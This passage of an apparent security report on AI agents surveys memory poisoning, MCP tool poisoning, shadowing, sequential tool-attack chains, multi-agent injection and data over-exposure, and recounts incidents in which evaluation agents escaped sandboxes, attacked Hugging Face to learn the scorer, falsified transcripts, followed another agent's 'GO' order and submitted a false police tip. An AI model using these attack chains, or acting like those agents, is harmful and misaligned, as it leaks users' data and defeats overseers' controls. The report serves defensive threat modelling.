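An origin label records whose text went into a stored item. In the supplier example, the software would mark Monday's note as coming from the web, and Thursday's session would then count as having untrusted input. The company would have to restrict that session or require approval for its emails. Meta similarly suggests filtering everything that enters a coding agent's context by author. The ordinary software should attach the label, since an injected instruction could cause the model to write a false one.

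A label has to stay attached when content is summarised or copied. If the assistant condenses five pages into one note and one page is hostile, the whole note has to be labelled untrusted. Over time, most of the memory may end up with that label, and users will be tempted to ignore it. Labels also do little against anything that can change the files directly, as MemoryTrap's script did.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the authority to supply information from the authority to set rules. A company could let the assistant use notes from outsiders as information but never as rules. This would help with the supplier example, where the note sets a rule about recipients. It would not stop a false fact, such as new bank details for a supplier, and MemGhost's planted memories included facts as well as preferences.

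Deleting memories after a set period limits how long a planted instruction can stay in memory. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, four unrelated sessions after exposure reduced the attack's success rate only from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with another. The period would therefore have to be very short to prevent most of the harm. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can plant a record immediately before the victim uses the agent. A short period also deletes the preferences that make memory useful.

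The agent may also have copied the instruction elsewhere before the note expires. Yang and colleagues found that agents that retrieved a planted instruction could write it into new entries, each of which would get a new expiry date. In 60% of first sessions in Gadgil and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5 followed a planted rule to add code that printed the user's private key. It did so in all of the later sessions, apparently because the code was already in the project and the model was less likely to treat it as suspicious. Deleting the rule between sessions would have left the code in place.

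Giving each user a separate memory seems the clearest improvement for services with many customers, because it would prevent the basic form of MINJA. An attacker would then have to take over the victim's account, which Dong and colleagues consider realistic. The software must enforce the separation both when it writes memories and when it retrieves them, because a private memory helps little if the search index still covers everyone's documents. Separation does not stop MemGhost, in which the attacker emails the victim and the assistant saves the false memory in the victim's own memory.

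Making changes to memory visible helps against that attack. When Zhang and colleagues had the user ask the assistant what it had checked and done, the rate of complete success fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and to 23.2% on Claude's agent software with Sonnet 4.6. The rate fell on OpenClaw mostly because the assistant revealed what it had done. It still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the answer and then delete the entry. When the assistant checks mail on a schedule, there may be no user present to ask.

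## Harmless tools that become harmful in combination

Both of the office assistant's sessions satisfied Meta's Rule of Two, yet together they let an attacker steal a contract summary. Tools can combine in the same way within a single session. A set of tools can be unsafe even if a reviewer has correctly judged each one harmless on its own, because the harm can come from how the tools connect.

### Why safety does not carry over from the parts to the whole

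*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves formally that harmless tools can become harmful in combination. Spera models a system as a set of abilities, with rules under which several abilities together produce a new one. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

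Let r be the ability to read private files, s the ability to send mail to strangers, and t the theft of a file. The only rule is that r and s together produce t. Then:

- cl({r}) = {r}, which is safe
- cl({s}) = {s}, which is safe
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, t}, which is unsafe

Spera's own counterexample has this form and is deliberately minimal. Spera also acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. The proof is still useful because it shows that certifying tools one at a time can't guarantee that they are safe together, however careful the certifier is.

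A reviewer can't rule out harmful combinations of an agent's tools by checking each connection, because the model can copy anything one tool returns into the arguments of any other.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly the number of possible sequences grows when an agent combines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that prepare it for a type of task. A skill with two abilities allows four sequences that use each ability at most once (either ability alone, or both in either order). Two such skills allow eight sequences if the agent keeps them apart, but 64 if it can mix them. Most of the 56 new sequences are probably useless or harmless, but a scanner that examines one skill at a time can't detect any of them.

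The researchers then tested real skills from public marketplaces, choosing pairs whose abilities could together produce one of eight harmful results, such as credential theft. Three security scanners each passed about 98% of the chosen skills. When the prompt contained only an ordinary task, the harmful result occurred in 17.0% of the chosen pairs and 3.1% of pairs picked at random. In one case, two skills leaked secret keys while each worked as intended. One loaded the keys from a local file along with other settings, and the other sent them to an outside address.

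The rate for random pairs is low, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. A user with 20 skills has 190 pairs, and at 3.1% about six of them would misbehave in a test like this one. This is only a rough estimate, because many everyday tasks would never use both skills in a pair.

### A census of MCP tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined how many publicly available MCP tools an attacker could combine to steal data. Their attack has three stages:

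1. **Parasitic ingestion.** A user asks for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains the attacker's instructions, and the search tool brings it into the context.
2. **Privacy collection.** The agent obeys and uses a file tool to read a settings file that contains secret keys.
3. **Privacy disclosure.** The agent uses a mail tool to send the keys to the attacker.

This is the lethal trifecta in the order an attacker uses it. One server supplied all three parts in the GitHub case, but here each part can come from a different server. The attacker doesn't have to install anything or know how the victim's system is set up.

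The researchers collected 1,360 servers from two hosting platforms and a public list, keeping only those they could run with a standard command. Their software connected to each server and recorded the names, descriptions and expected inputs of its tools, for a total of 12,230 tools. A language model then assigned each tool to any of the three stages it could serve, and three people checked the assignments and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that looked useful to an attacker, judging by the recorded details.

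Next, the researchers tried those tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Each test prompt named the tool that the agent should use. Where possible, they planted fake secrets to see whether the tool read or sent them. A model examined the logs, and three people again checked its conclusions. The tests confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%).

| Stage | Role in this report's terms | Confirmed tools |
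|---|---|---|
| Parasitic ingestion | Untrusted source | 487 |
| Privacy collection | Private source | 406 |
| Privacy disclosure | Sink | 190 |

The rows add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools had more than one role. The other 1,043 had only one, so a reviewer who looked for tools that could steal data on their own would have passed nearly all of them. By the paper's count, only two servers offered all three roles, but there are 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million, ways to pick one tool for each role.

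Nobody installs all these tools, and many combinations would not work. The researchers built ten chains from popular tools and tried each ten times in Cursor, set to act without asking for approval. Nine of the chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a catalogue of music collections. The researchers think the model could not easily find a reason to use those three together.

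Results varied widely by model. On a chain that fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. DeepSeek R1 followed the attacker's instructions in 45 of 60 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 53 of 75. However, the attacks used three fixed prompt styles and did not adapt to the models that resisted them.

The census is good evidence that the parts for such an attack are common, including in well-known projects. Of the 370 servers, 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. The census does not show that 27.2% of deployments, or any other share, are exploitable. Estimating that share would require knowing which servers people connect to the same agent, what private data those servers can reach, and whether a person approves the calls. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures showing that about 20% of new users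 let their agent act without approval, rising to over 40% with experience.

The count of tools may also be too low. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others were complicated to set up or did not run reliably. The 4,604 tools that looked useful but were not confirmed are therefore not all harmless.

### Tool poisoning

The tools in the census may all have come from honest suppliers, but a dishonest supplier can also put instructions for the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning". The model reads the full description when choosing a tool, but the user often sees only a short summary.

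In a demonstration, a security company connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to read the user's secret keys and pass them as an extra argument. Cursor asked for approval before calling the tool, but the approval window did not show the keys.

A poisoned description can also affect other servers' tools. The host merges all descriptions into one registry, so the model reads text from one server while it decides how to use another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. In a second demonstration, the description of the adding tool contained a false rule about a trusted server's mail tool. Cursor then sent the user's mail to the attacker, even when the user had specified a different recipient. The adding tool never had to run, so a log of tool calls would list only the call to the trusted mail tool, with the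 attacker's address among its arguments.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not check what a tool's description contains. Descriptions of individual inputs can carry instructions too.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. They took the real tools of 45 live servers, added a poisoned tool to the model's instructions, and recorded which call the model made in response to an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm. Across 1,348 cases and 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

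The most effective attacks changed an argument, such as the recipient of an email, in a tool call that the user wanted. They succeeded 46.7% of the time, perhaps because the call still looked correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are historical, but the results show that an agent can be hijacked through a tool it never calls.

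### Dependencies that arrive at run time

A server's tool descriptions can change after a company has read and approved them, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Microsoft (2026) describes how this might happen to an agent that handles invoices. The agent uses the company's supplier records, its mail and an outside service that checks bank details. After the company has approved the service, an attacker adds hidden instructions to its description. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its request to the service. The service answers normally and passes the summary to the attacker.

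Suppliers of ordinary software can also turn malicious. But as Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, a conventional program declares its libraries in advance, so a team can check and pin their versions before release. An agent acquires many of its dependencies while it works, including documents, tools and services, and the model may choose them by how well their descriptions match the task.

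An attacker can interfere at three points:

- **Discovery.** The attacker writes a description that resembles common requests, so that the agent picks the attacker's tool over the genuine one. Models also invent plausible names for software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register those names.
- **Implementation.** The agent picks the right tool, but the tool's code, or a package that it installs, is malicious.
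- **Invocation.** The tool and its code are both sound, but the attacker gets the agent to use them with authority that the task did not call for.

Invariant Labs recommends that the host store a fingerprint of each approved description and check it before use. This would catch the change in Microsoft's example, but not a remote server that keeps its description and starts returning hostile text in its results. Approving a server therefore still means partly trusting its future behaviour.

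### Harmful sequences of harmless calls

The attacker can also be the agent's user, who asks for a series of steps that each look reasonable. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP file, delete the original as a duplicate, and then clear out old ZIP files. The last step destroys the only copy. An attacker might do this from a stolen or shared account.

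STAC, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, generates such attacks automatically. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. Another runs the calls in a test environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-sounding requests for all the calls except the last, and the software turns these into a conversation that appears to have already taken place. The agent under test receives this history, and a planning model then has up to three turns to get it to make the final call.

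Across 483 cases and eight models, including GPT-4.1, the attacks' average success rate was 80.0% on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. Fewer than 2% of the attacker's requests looked harmful on their own. Defensive prompts did not help for long. Asking GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut the first-turn success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it rose to 86.7%.

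The sequence mattered less than the headline figure makes it seem. In a comparison on 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, but a single request for the same final action succeeded 72.8% of the time. The false history therefore added about 22 percentage points.

The attacker in these tests also knew all the tools and data in advance. On real MCP servers, where the attacker had to discover them, STAC succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks improvised without a prepared chain. The 35.5% rate is probably closer to what an outsider with a stolen account could achieve against GPT-4.1. All eight models are now old.

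Li and colleagues did not test attacks hidden in outside content, or monitors that examine the record of a whole session. Their results apply most directly to access controls that check one call at a time. In the patent example, such a control would have to reject compressing a file, deleting a duplicate or tidying a folder, and there is no good reason to reject any of these on its own.

### When several agents share the work

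Suppose the company tries to prevent dangerous combinations by dividing the office assistant's tools among a team of agents. A reader fetches web pages, a researcher searches the company's files, and a sender writes mail. A lead agent with no tools of its own delegates subtasks to the other three and receives their reports. None of the four has all three parts of the trifecta.

The user asks the lead agent to compare a supplier's prices with last year's and send the result to Dana. The supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to copy all price comparisons to the attacker's address. The reader includes this in its report as one of the supplier's requirements. The lead agent asks the researcher for last year's contract, then asks the sender to mail the comparison to both Dana and the attacker's address. The attacker receives the contract prices, even though the reader sent no mail and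 the sender never saw the page.

The attacker's text gained authority each time one agent passed it to another. It started on a stranger's web page, then appeared in another agent's report, and finally reached the sending agent as an order from the lead agent. Because the lead agent acts for the user, the sending agent had no obvious reason to question the order. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, list summaries, extracted data and delegated subtasks as ways one malicious page can affect agents that never read it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that delegation can leave no agent with complete authority over a task, and that supervising agents accept results without verifying them.

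*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) tested systems that delegate tasks such as browsing and running code to separate agents, and that trust these agents to report truthfully on their work. A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, even though the browsing and code tools belonged to different agents. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

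Separation can still help if the messages between agents are restricted enough. If the reading agent could return only a price and a date, it could not pass on the hidden instruction. But most teams of agents exchange free text because it makes them flexible.

### Whether least privilege for each tool is enough

A security engineer might object that the tools in all these examples have too much power. On this view, few harmful combinations would remain if every tool followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give each component only the permissions its job requires.

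Narrow permissions prevent many harmful combinations and make the rest less damaging. A file tool limited to one folder can leak only that folder, and a mail tool limited to coworkers can't send data to most attackers. Zhao and colleagues name the lack of least privilege as one of two root causes of their attack. The other is that outside text can influence later tool calls.

A tool's job may require the same permission that an attacker needs. In Microsoft's example, the agent's query stayed within the analyst's own permissions, and the request went to a service the company had approved. The agent needs to read supplier records and contact that service to check bank details, so removing either permission would mean giving up the task. Microsoft therefore recommends "least agency, not just least privilege", which includes switching off tools the agent does not need and requiring a person's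 approval for actions with serious consequences.

Least privilege works better when applied to the whole task instead of to each tool, because the tools are then considered together. But some tasks still need untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, such as comparing a supplier's web page with an old contract and emailing the result. A fixed list of permissions is not precise enough for these tasks. The mail tool can safely send the supplier a thank-you note but not last year's prices, and its permissions don't distinguish between the two because they don't record where a message's contents came from.

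## Leaks that need no attacker

The office assistant can also send last year's prices to a supplier by mistake. Two failure modes, over-exposure and unauthorised action, don't need an attacker to inject text. In over-exposure, the agent does what the user asked but sends more data than the task called for. In unauthorised action, the agent takes a step that nobody approved in order to finish the task.

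Over-exposure can happen whenever an agent can access private data and produce output that someone else can read. If the assistant can search files and send mail but never reads anything an outsider wrote, it satisfies Meta's Rule of Two, but it can still email Dana the wrong spreadsheet.

### Sending more than the user asked

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define over-exposure by comparing four sets of data: what the agent retrieved, what it sent, what the user intended to send, and what the task needed even though the user did not mention it. The over-exposed data is

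(sent − (intended ∪ needed)) ∩ retrieved

A leak is any data from the source the agent read that the agent then sent, though the user did not intend it to and the task did not need it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email an auditor the payment date and amount from a transaction record. The file tool returns the whole record, and the agent puts all of it in the email.

- retrieved = {date, amount, card number, security code}
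- sent = {date, amount, card number, security code}
- intended = {date, amount}
- needed = {}
- over-exposed = {card number, security code}

The needed set is empty here, but it might contain the currency if the auditor could not interpret the amount without it.

Only the current request determines what the user intended, so a general consent clause in a provider's terms of service does not make it acceptable to send a card number the request did not call for. A recipient counts as a third party even if the user chose them, so an email to that person can expose more data than the user intended. Restricting the mail tool to coworkers does little to prevent this, because a colleague who is allowed to see a quote may have no right to see the salaries in the same file.

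Lin and colleagues attribute over-exposure to tools that return whole records regardless of the task, and to models that judge poorly which parts of a record belong in a message.

### How AgentRaft finds over-exposure

AgentRaft is software that tests an agent for over-exposure in three stages:

1. It maps which tool outputs can feed which inputs. It first compares data types to discard pairs of functions that can't connect, then has a language model judge whether the remaining connections make sense. The result is a graph with, for example, an arrow from reading a file to sending an email.
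2. It writes prompts from the graph. It lists every path without loops from a function that retrieves user data to one that sends data to a third party. For each path, it chooses which fields of a made-up record the user wants to share, and a model writes a natural request for them. Choosing the fields first means the software knows exactly what the user intended.
3. It runs the prompts and inspects what the agent sends. It follows the unrequested fields through the agent's log, even if the agent has reworded them. Three models then vote on whether leaving out each field would have prevented the agent from fulfilling the request.

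The researchers built four test agents, for office work, software development, social platforms and data analysis. They chose these areas by studying 6,675 tools from a public MCP directory, though the agents had only 233 functions in total. AgentRaft tested 474 paths with five prompts each and flagged 319 of them. The researchers confirmed 295 of the flagged paths (92.48%) by hand.

For the office agent, AgentRaft covered 98.68% of the affected paths with 150 prompts. Unguided prompting, in which a model invents requests without the graph, covered no more than 20% after 300. Generating, running and checking the 150 prompts took about half an hour, so a company could repeat such a test whenever its tools change.

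The 98.68% is less impressive than it looks because it represents 75 of 76 paths, all for one agent, that AgentRaft itself had flagged earlier and the researchers had confirmed. The total leaves out any path that AgentRaft can't find, so unguided prompting got no credit for finding one. Lin and colleagues do not estimate what share of all over-exposure their method detects, because nobody can list every request a user might make. When they compared AgentRaft's graphs with graphs they had made by hand, they found that it had missed 67 of 720 connections. Still, the comparison with unguided prompting is good evidence that a graph helps testers reach sequences of tool calls that random requests rarely trigger.

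### Over-exposure in five existing agents

The researchers then tested the same 474 paths on five existing agents. In 2,337 of these tests, the agent followed the intended path at least once, and in 759 of those (32.48%) it over-exposed data. In the runs with over-exposure, 79.57% of the transmitted fields were neither requested nor needed, or about four surplus fields for every field that belonged in the message.

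| Agent | Share of runs that over-exposed data |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.67% |
| Hermes | 23.43% |
| OpenClaw | 30.62% |
| Gemini CLI | 32.18% |
| Codex | 33.60% |

All five agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the differences come mainly from the software around the model, which affects how much retrieved text the agent keeps and passes on. The table therefore doesn't show how Claude Code performs with a Claude model, or Codex with an OpenAI model. The type of work mattered even more than the agent. Agents over-exposed data in 41.83% of runs on social platforms but only 4.70% of runs in data analysis.

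These rates come from tests designed to reveal the problem. The researchers built the tools from published specifications and had a model generate records containing personal details. Every prompt was meant to move data from a private source to a third party. Many everyday tasks send nothing to anyone, so the rates do not imply that a third of an agent's ordinary work leaks data.

The majority vote could also fail if the three models tended to miss the same fields, though the office tests showed little sign of this. Individually, the models missed 22, 19 and 16 of 168 over-exposed fields. The vote missed three, compared with about six expected if the models' errors were independent.

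A bigger problem is that the models count a field as needed only if the request would fail without it. An invoice number is useful in an email about a payment, and many users would happily include it, but it would count as over-exposed because the auditor could manage without it. The human checkers applied the same standard, so their agreement with the models doesn't show that users would object. The 759 cases probably include some harmless extras like this, as well as a few plain errors by the voting models. The researchers also found serious leaks of login secrets and bulk customer data among the cases they inspected by hand.

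### Credentials nobody asked for

An agent can also collect far more than it needs before it sends anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported in November that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live production passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and it also leaked HR tokens.

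Here the agent read the variables because a file was missing, though a hijacked agent might have read them too, as in the attacks on code sandboxes. Once a secret is in an agent's context, it can end up in a reply, a log or a file that the agent writes.

People leak credentials without agents, but AI assistance may make leaks more common. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that the security company GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets leaked in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits co-authored by AI assistants were twice as likely to leak a secret. This correlation may not be causal. Developers who use assistants may be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects, and they may have typed some of the leaked secrets themselves.

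### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work in separate sandboxes, without internet access or contact with one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway. Without direction from any human, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

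Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

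The incident also leaked data. Some agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could have read it.

Agents could leave messages for each other and reach the internet through one internal service, although OpenAI had assumed that neither connection existed. The service was meant only to let agents install software packages, but it was also both a store and a sink.

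OpenAI's records contained warnings well before July. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. One internal team noticed both late that month, but the leaders who responded to a service outage in early July did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not run its monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

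Agents also trusted one another's authority, as the sending agent in the earlier example trusted its lead agent. One agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. No attacker had planted the order. Some other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

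This incident is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do something similar. The agents were assigned to attack software, they ran with reduced safeguards, and the main model was an unusually persistent one that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

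### Shortcuts in ordinary tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic described four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach the company's systems and the exercise's fictional target had the same name.

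The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) are less severe but more relevant to the office assistant. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, working around a restriction when the model can't finish the task as given.

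Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

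Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude sent a tip to the police through a web form on 18 July, and that Anthropic found it in its test logs only on 28 September, 72 days later. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The tip leaked no private data, but it crossed the trust boundary, and the same form could have carried a customer's details.

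The October cases show that an agent with ordinary work can take such a step when neither its task nor any text it reads has anything to do with hacking. Because they are only examples, they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal.

### The agent as a possible origin of harm

A threat model normally lists outsiders, insiders and suppliers who might cause harm. It should also list the agent itself, even if the agent isn't malicious. An ordinary program usually stops or reports an error when it can't open a file, but an agent adds the error message to its context and chooses another action, which may be one that nobody considered when setting its permissions.

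An analyst can look for these actions by taking a normal task and asking what the agent could do if the expected step failed. Suppose the supplier's latest quote is in a folder that the office assistant can't open. The assistant might search the sandbox for the folder's password, or ask the supplier for another copy and mention last year's price to identify the product. Either would be a reasonable attempt to complete the task, but mentioning the price would weaken the company's position in its next negotiation.

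The incidents also show why analysts should check that boundaries work in practice.

| Evaluation | What its designers relied on | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests | Separate sandboxes to keep agents apart | Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests | Sandboxes without internet access | Agents reached the internet through a shared service |
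| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | An environment without internet access | A configuration error had left the connection open |
| Anthropic's tasks on random web pages | A list of prohibited actions | Claude submitted a police form that the list did not cover |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now wants evaluators to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim is false, the model has no instruction to stay offline and may treat the internet it finds as part of a simulation.

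Checking a boundary once is not enough. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Teams therefore also have to watch what agents do while they run, without relying only on the agents' own explanations. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed its most worrying incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Action logs may be unreliable too, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Network records kept outside the agents' reach would be harder to falsify.

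Network monitoring will not catch most over-exposure. The email with the card number goes to the right auditor through an approved mail tool, so someone has to compare its contents with the user's request to notice the mistake.

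## Mapping possible paths before the system runs

OpenAI learned that its package service was both a store and a sink only after agents had used it as both. A security team would rather find such connections before the system runs. Most teams start with a published list of general threats to agents. They then need a map of their own system to see which of those threats could occur there.

### Four catalogues of threats

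Four catalogues now cover agents in some depth. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) groups risks into ten broad categories. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) sorts attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are immediate aims such as gaining access or avoiding detection. Microsoft's catalogue lists failure modes. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, describes MAESTRO, a method that divides a system into layers and lists the threats to each.

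| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Evidence behind it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | A category of risk | Incidents, demonstrations and expert review | Categories too broad to point to a component |
| ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Research and case studies, with a maturity grade for each technique | Little room for harm without an attacker |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | A way the system can fail | Forecasts and interviews at first, then a year of red teaming | No published counts |
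| MAESTRO | A threat to one layer, or one that crosses layers | Mostly reasoning from invented scenarios | Little sign of which threats occur in practice |

OWASP's announcement names an example for six of the ten categories:

| Category | Named example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The GitHub MCP attack |
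| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| Insecure communication between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | None |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None |
| Rogue agents | Replit |

ATLAS is the most detailed of the four. Its maturity grades are Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. They also report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 new case studies and a move to monthly updates. But ATLAS describes every tactic in terms of what "the adversary" wants, so it has no obvious place for an agent that emails an auditor a card number by mistake.

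Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* explains that its first version, from April 2025, came from a failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, which engineers also use for machinery, analysts list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. The second version, from June 2026, draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. Microsoft reports that the attacks confirmed some predictions and disproved others.

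The update added seven failure modes. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker biases later steps by introducing material early in a session, although no single step looks wrong. Another is a visual attack on agents that operate a screen, which can use text too small for a person to read. The red team got around human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure mode, but Microsoft describes the rate only as "very high frequency". Without the number of attempts, a reader can't compare the failure modes or estimate how often one would occur elsewhere.

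MAESTRO's seven layers are the model, data operations, the agent framework, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents and users. An analyst assigns the system's parts to layers, lists the threats within and across layers, assesses the risks, plans and carries out mitigations, and monitors the result. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container and uses it to corrupt the agent's data, which corrupts the next version of the model. Of the four catalogues, MAESTRO comes closest to describing a path, though the path runs between layers and not between particular tools.

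The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the seven layers to ten. Leath and Huang write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026) that companies have agents in production without threat models for them, although the method has been available. Teams may therefore need something else more than they need extra layers.

The same people helped write several of the four catalogues, so a threat's appearance in all four is weaker evidence than it looks. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations on the list that became ATLAS. Leaders of Microsoft's red team also reviewed OWASP's ten categories, as did the chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that helped MITRE write its first techniques for agents. Huang contributed to OWASP's earlier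 list for language models. This overlap has also helped the catalogues' vocabularies converge.

### Why a list is not enough

According to Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by a software consultancy, teams without a shared vocabulary for threats often overlook risks or treat security as box-ticking. A list of threats also helps analysts catch omissions. For example, an analyst who has thought only about email may see "memory poisoning" and remember the agent's notes.

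OWASP's categories do not follow the paths that data takes, however. EchoLeak and the GitHub attack both combined untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. OWASP uses EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack and the GitHub attack as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, though the GitHub server was official and worked as designed. An analyst who checked the assistant's suppliers and found them all honest could rule out the supply chain category and still leave the assistant open to the GitHub attack.

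A list also can't show which threats are reachable in a given system. Suppose one company gives the office assistant all six tools, and another divides the assistant's work into the research and office sessions described earlier. MITRE's entry for exfiltration through a tool call applies to both companies, because both assistants can send mail. An email from a stranger can lead straight to a theft in the first company, but that path doesn't exist in the second, where no session can both read the inbox and send mail.

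Microsoft advises teams to ask of each failure mode whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. This is good advice, but the conditions are the hardest part to determine, and they depend on how the system's parts connect.

Past attacks can show how techniques combine into paths. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order in which attackers used them. This revealed chokepoints, which are techniques that many of the attacks relied on. A company with a new agent has no incidents to study, so it has to work from the agent's design.

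Attackers make similar maps. MITRE D3FEND's *Tool Definitions* describes how they list an agent's tools to find data sources, such as SharePoint, and ways to send data out, such as email. Microsoft's red team often learned how a system was built by asking the agent, and many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on this information.

### The flow graph

A flow graph, drawn before the system runs, maps how data could pass between the system's components. Each node is a tool, an input or a store. An arrow (a directed edge) goes from one node to another if data from the first could end up in a call to the second. Labels mark each node as an untrusted source, a private source, a sink, or more than one of these.

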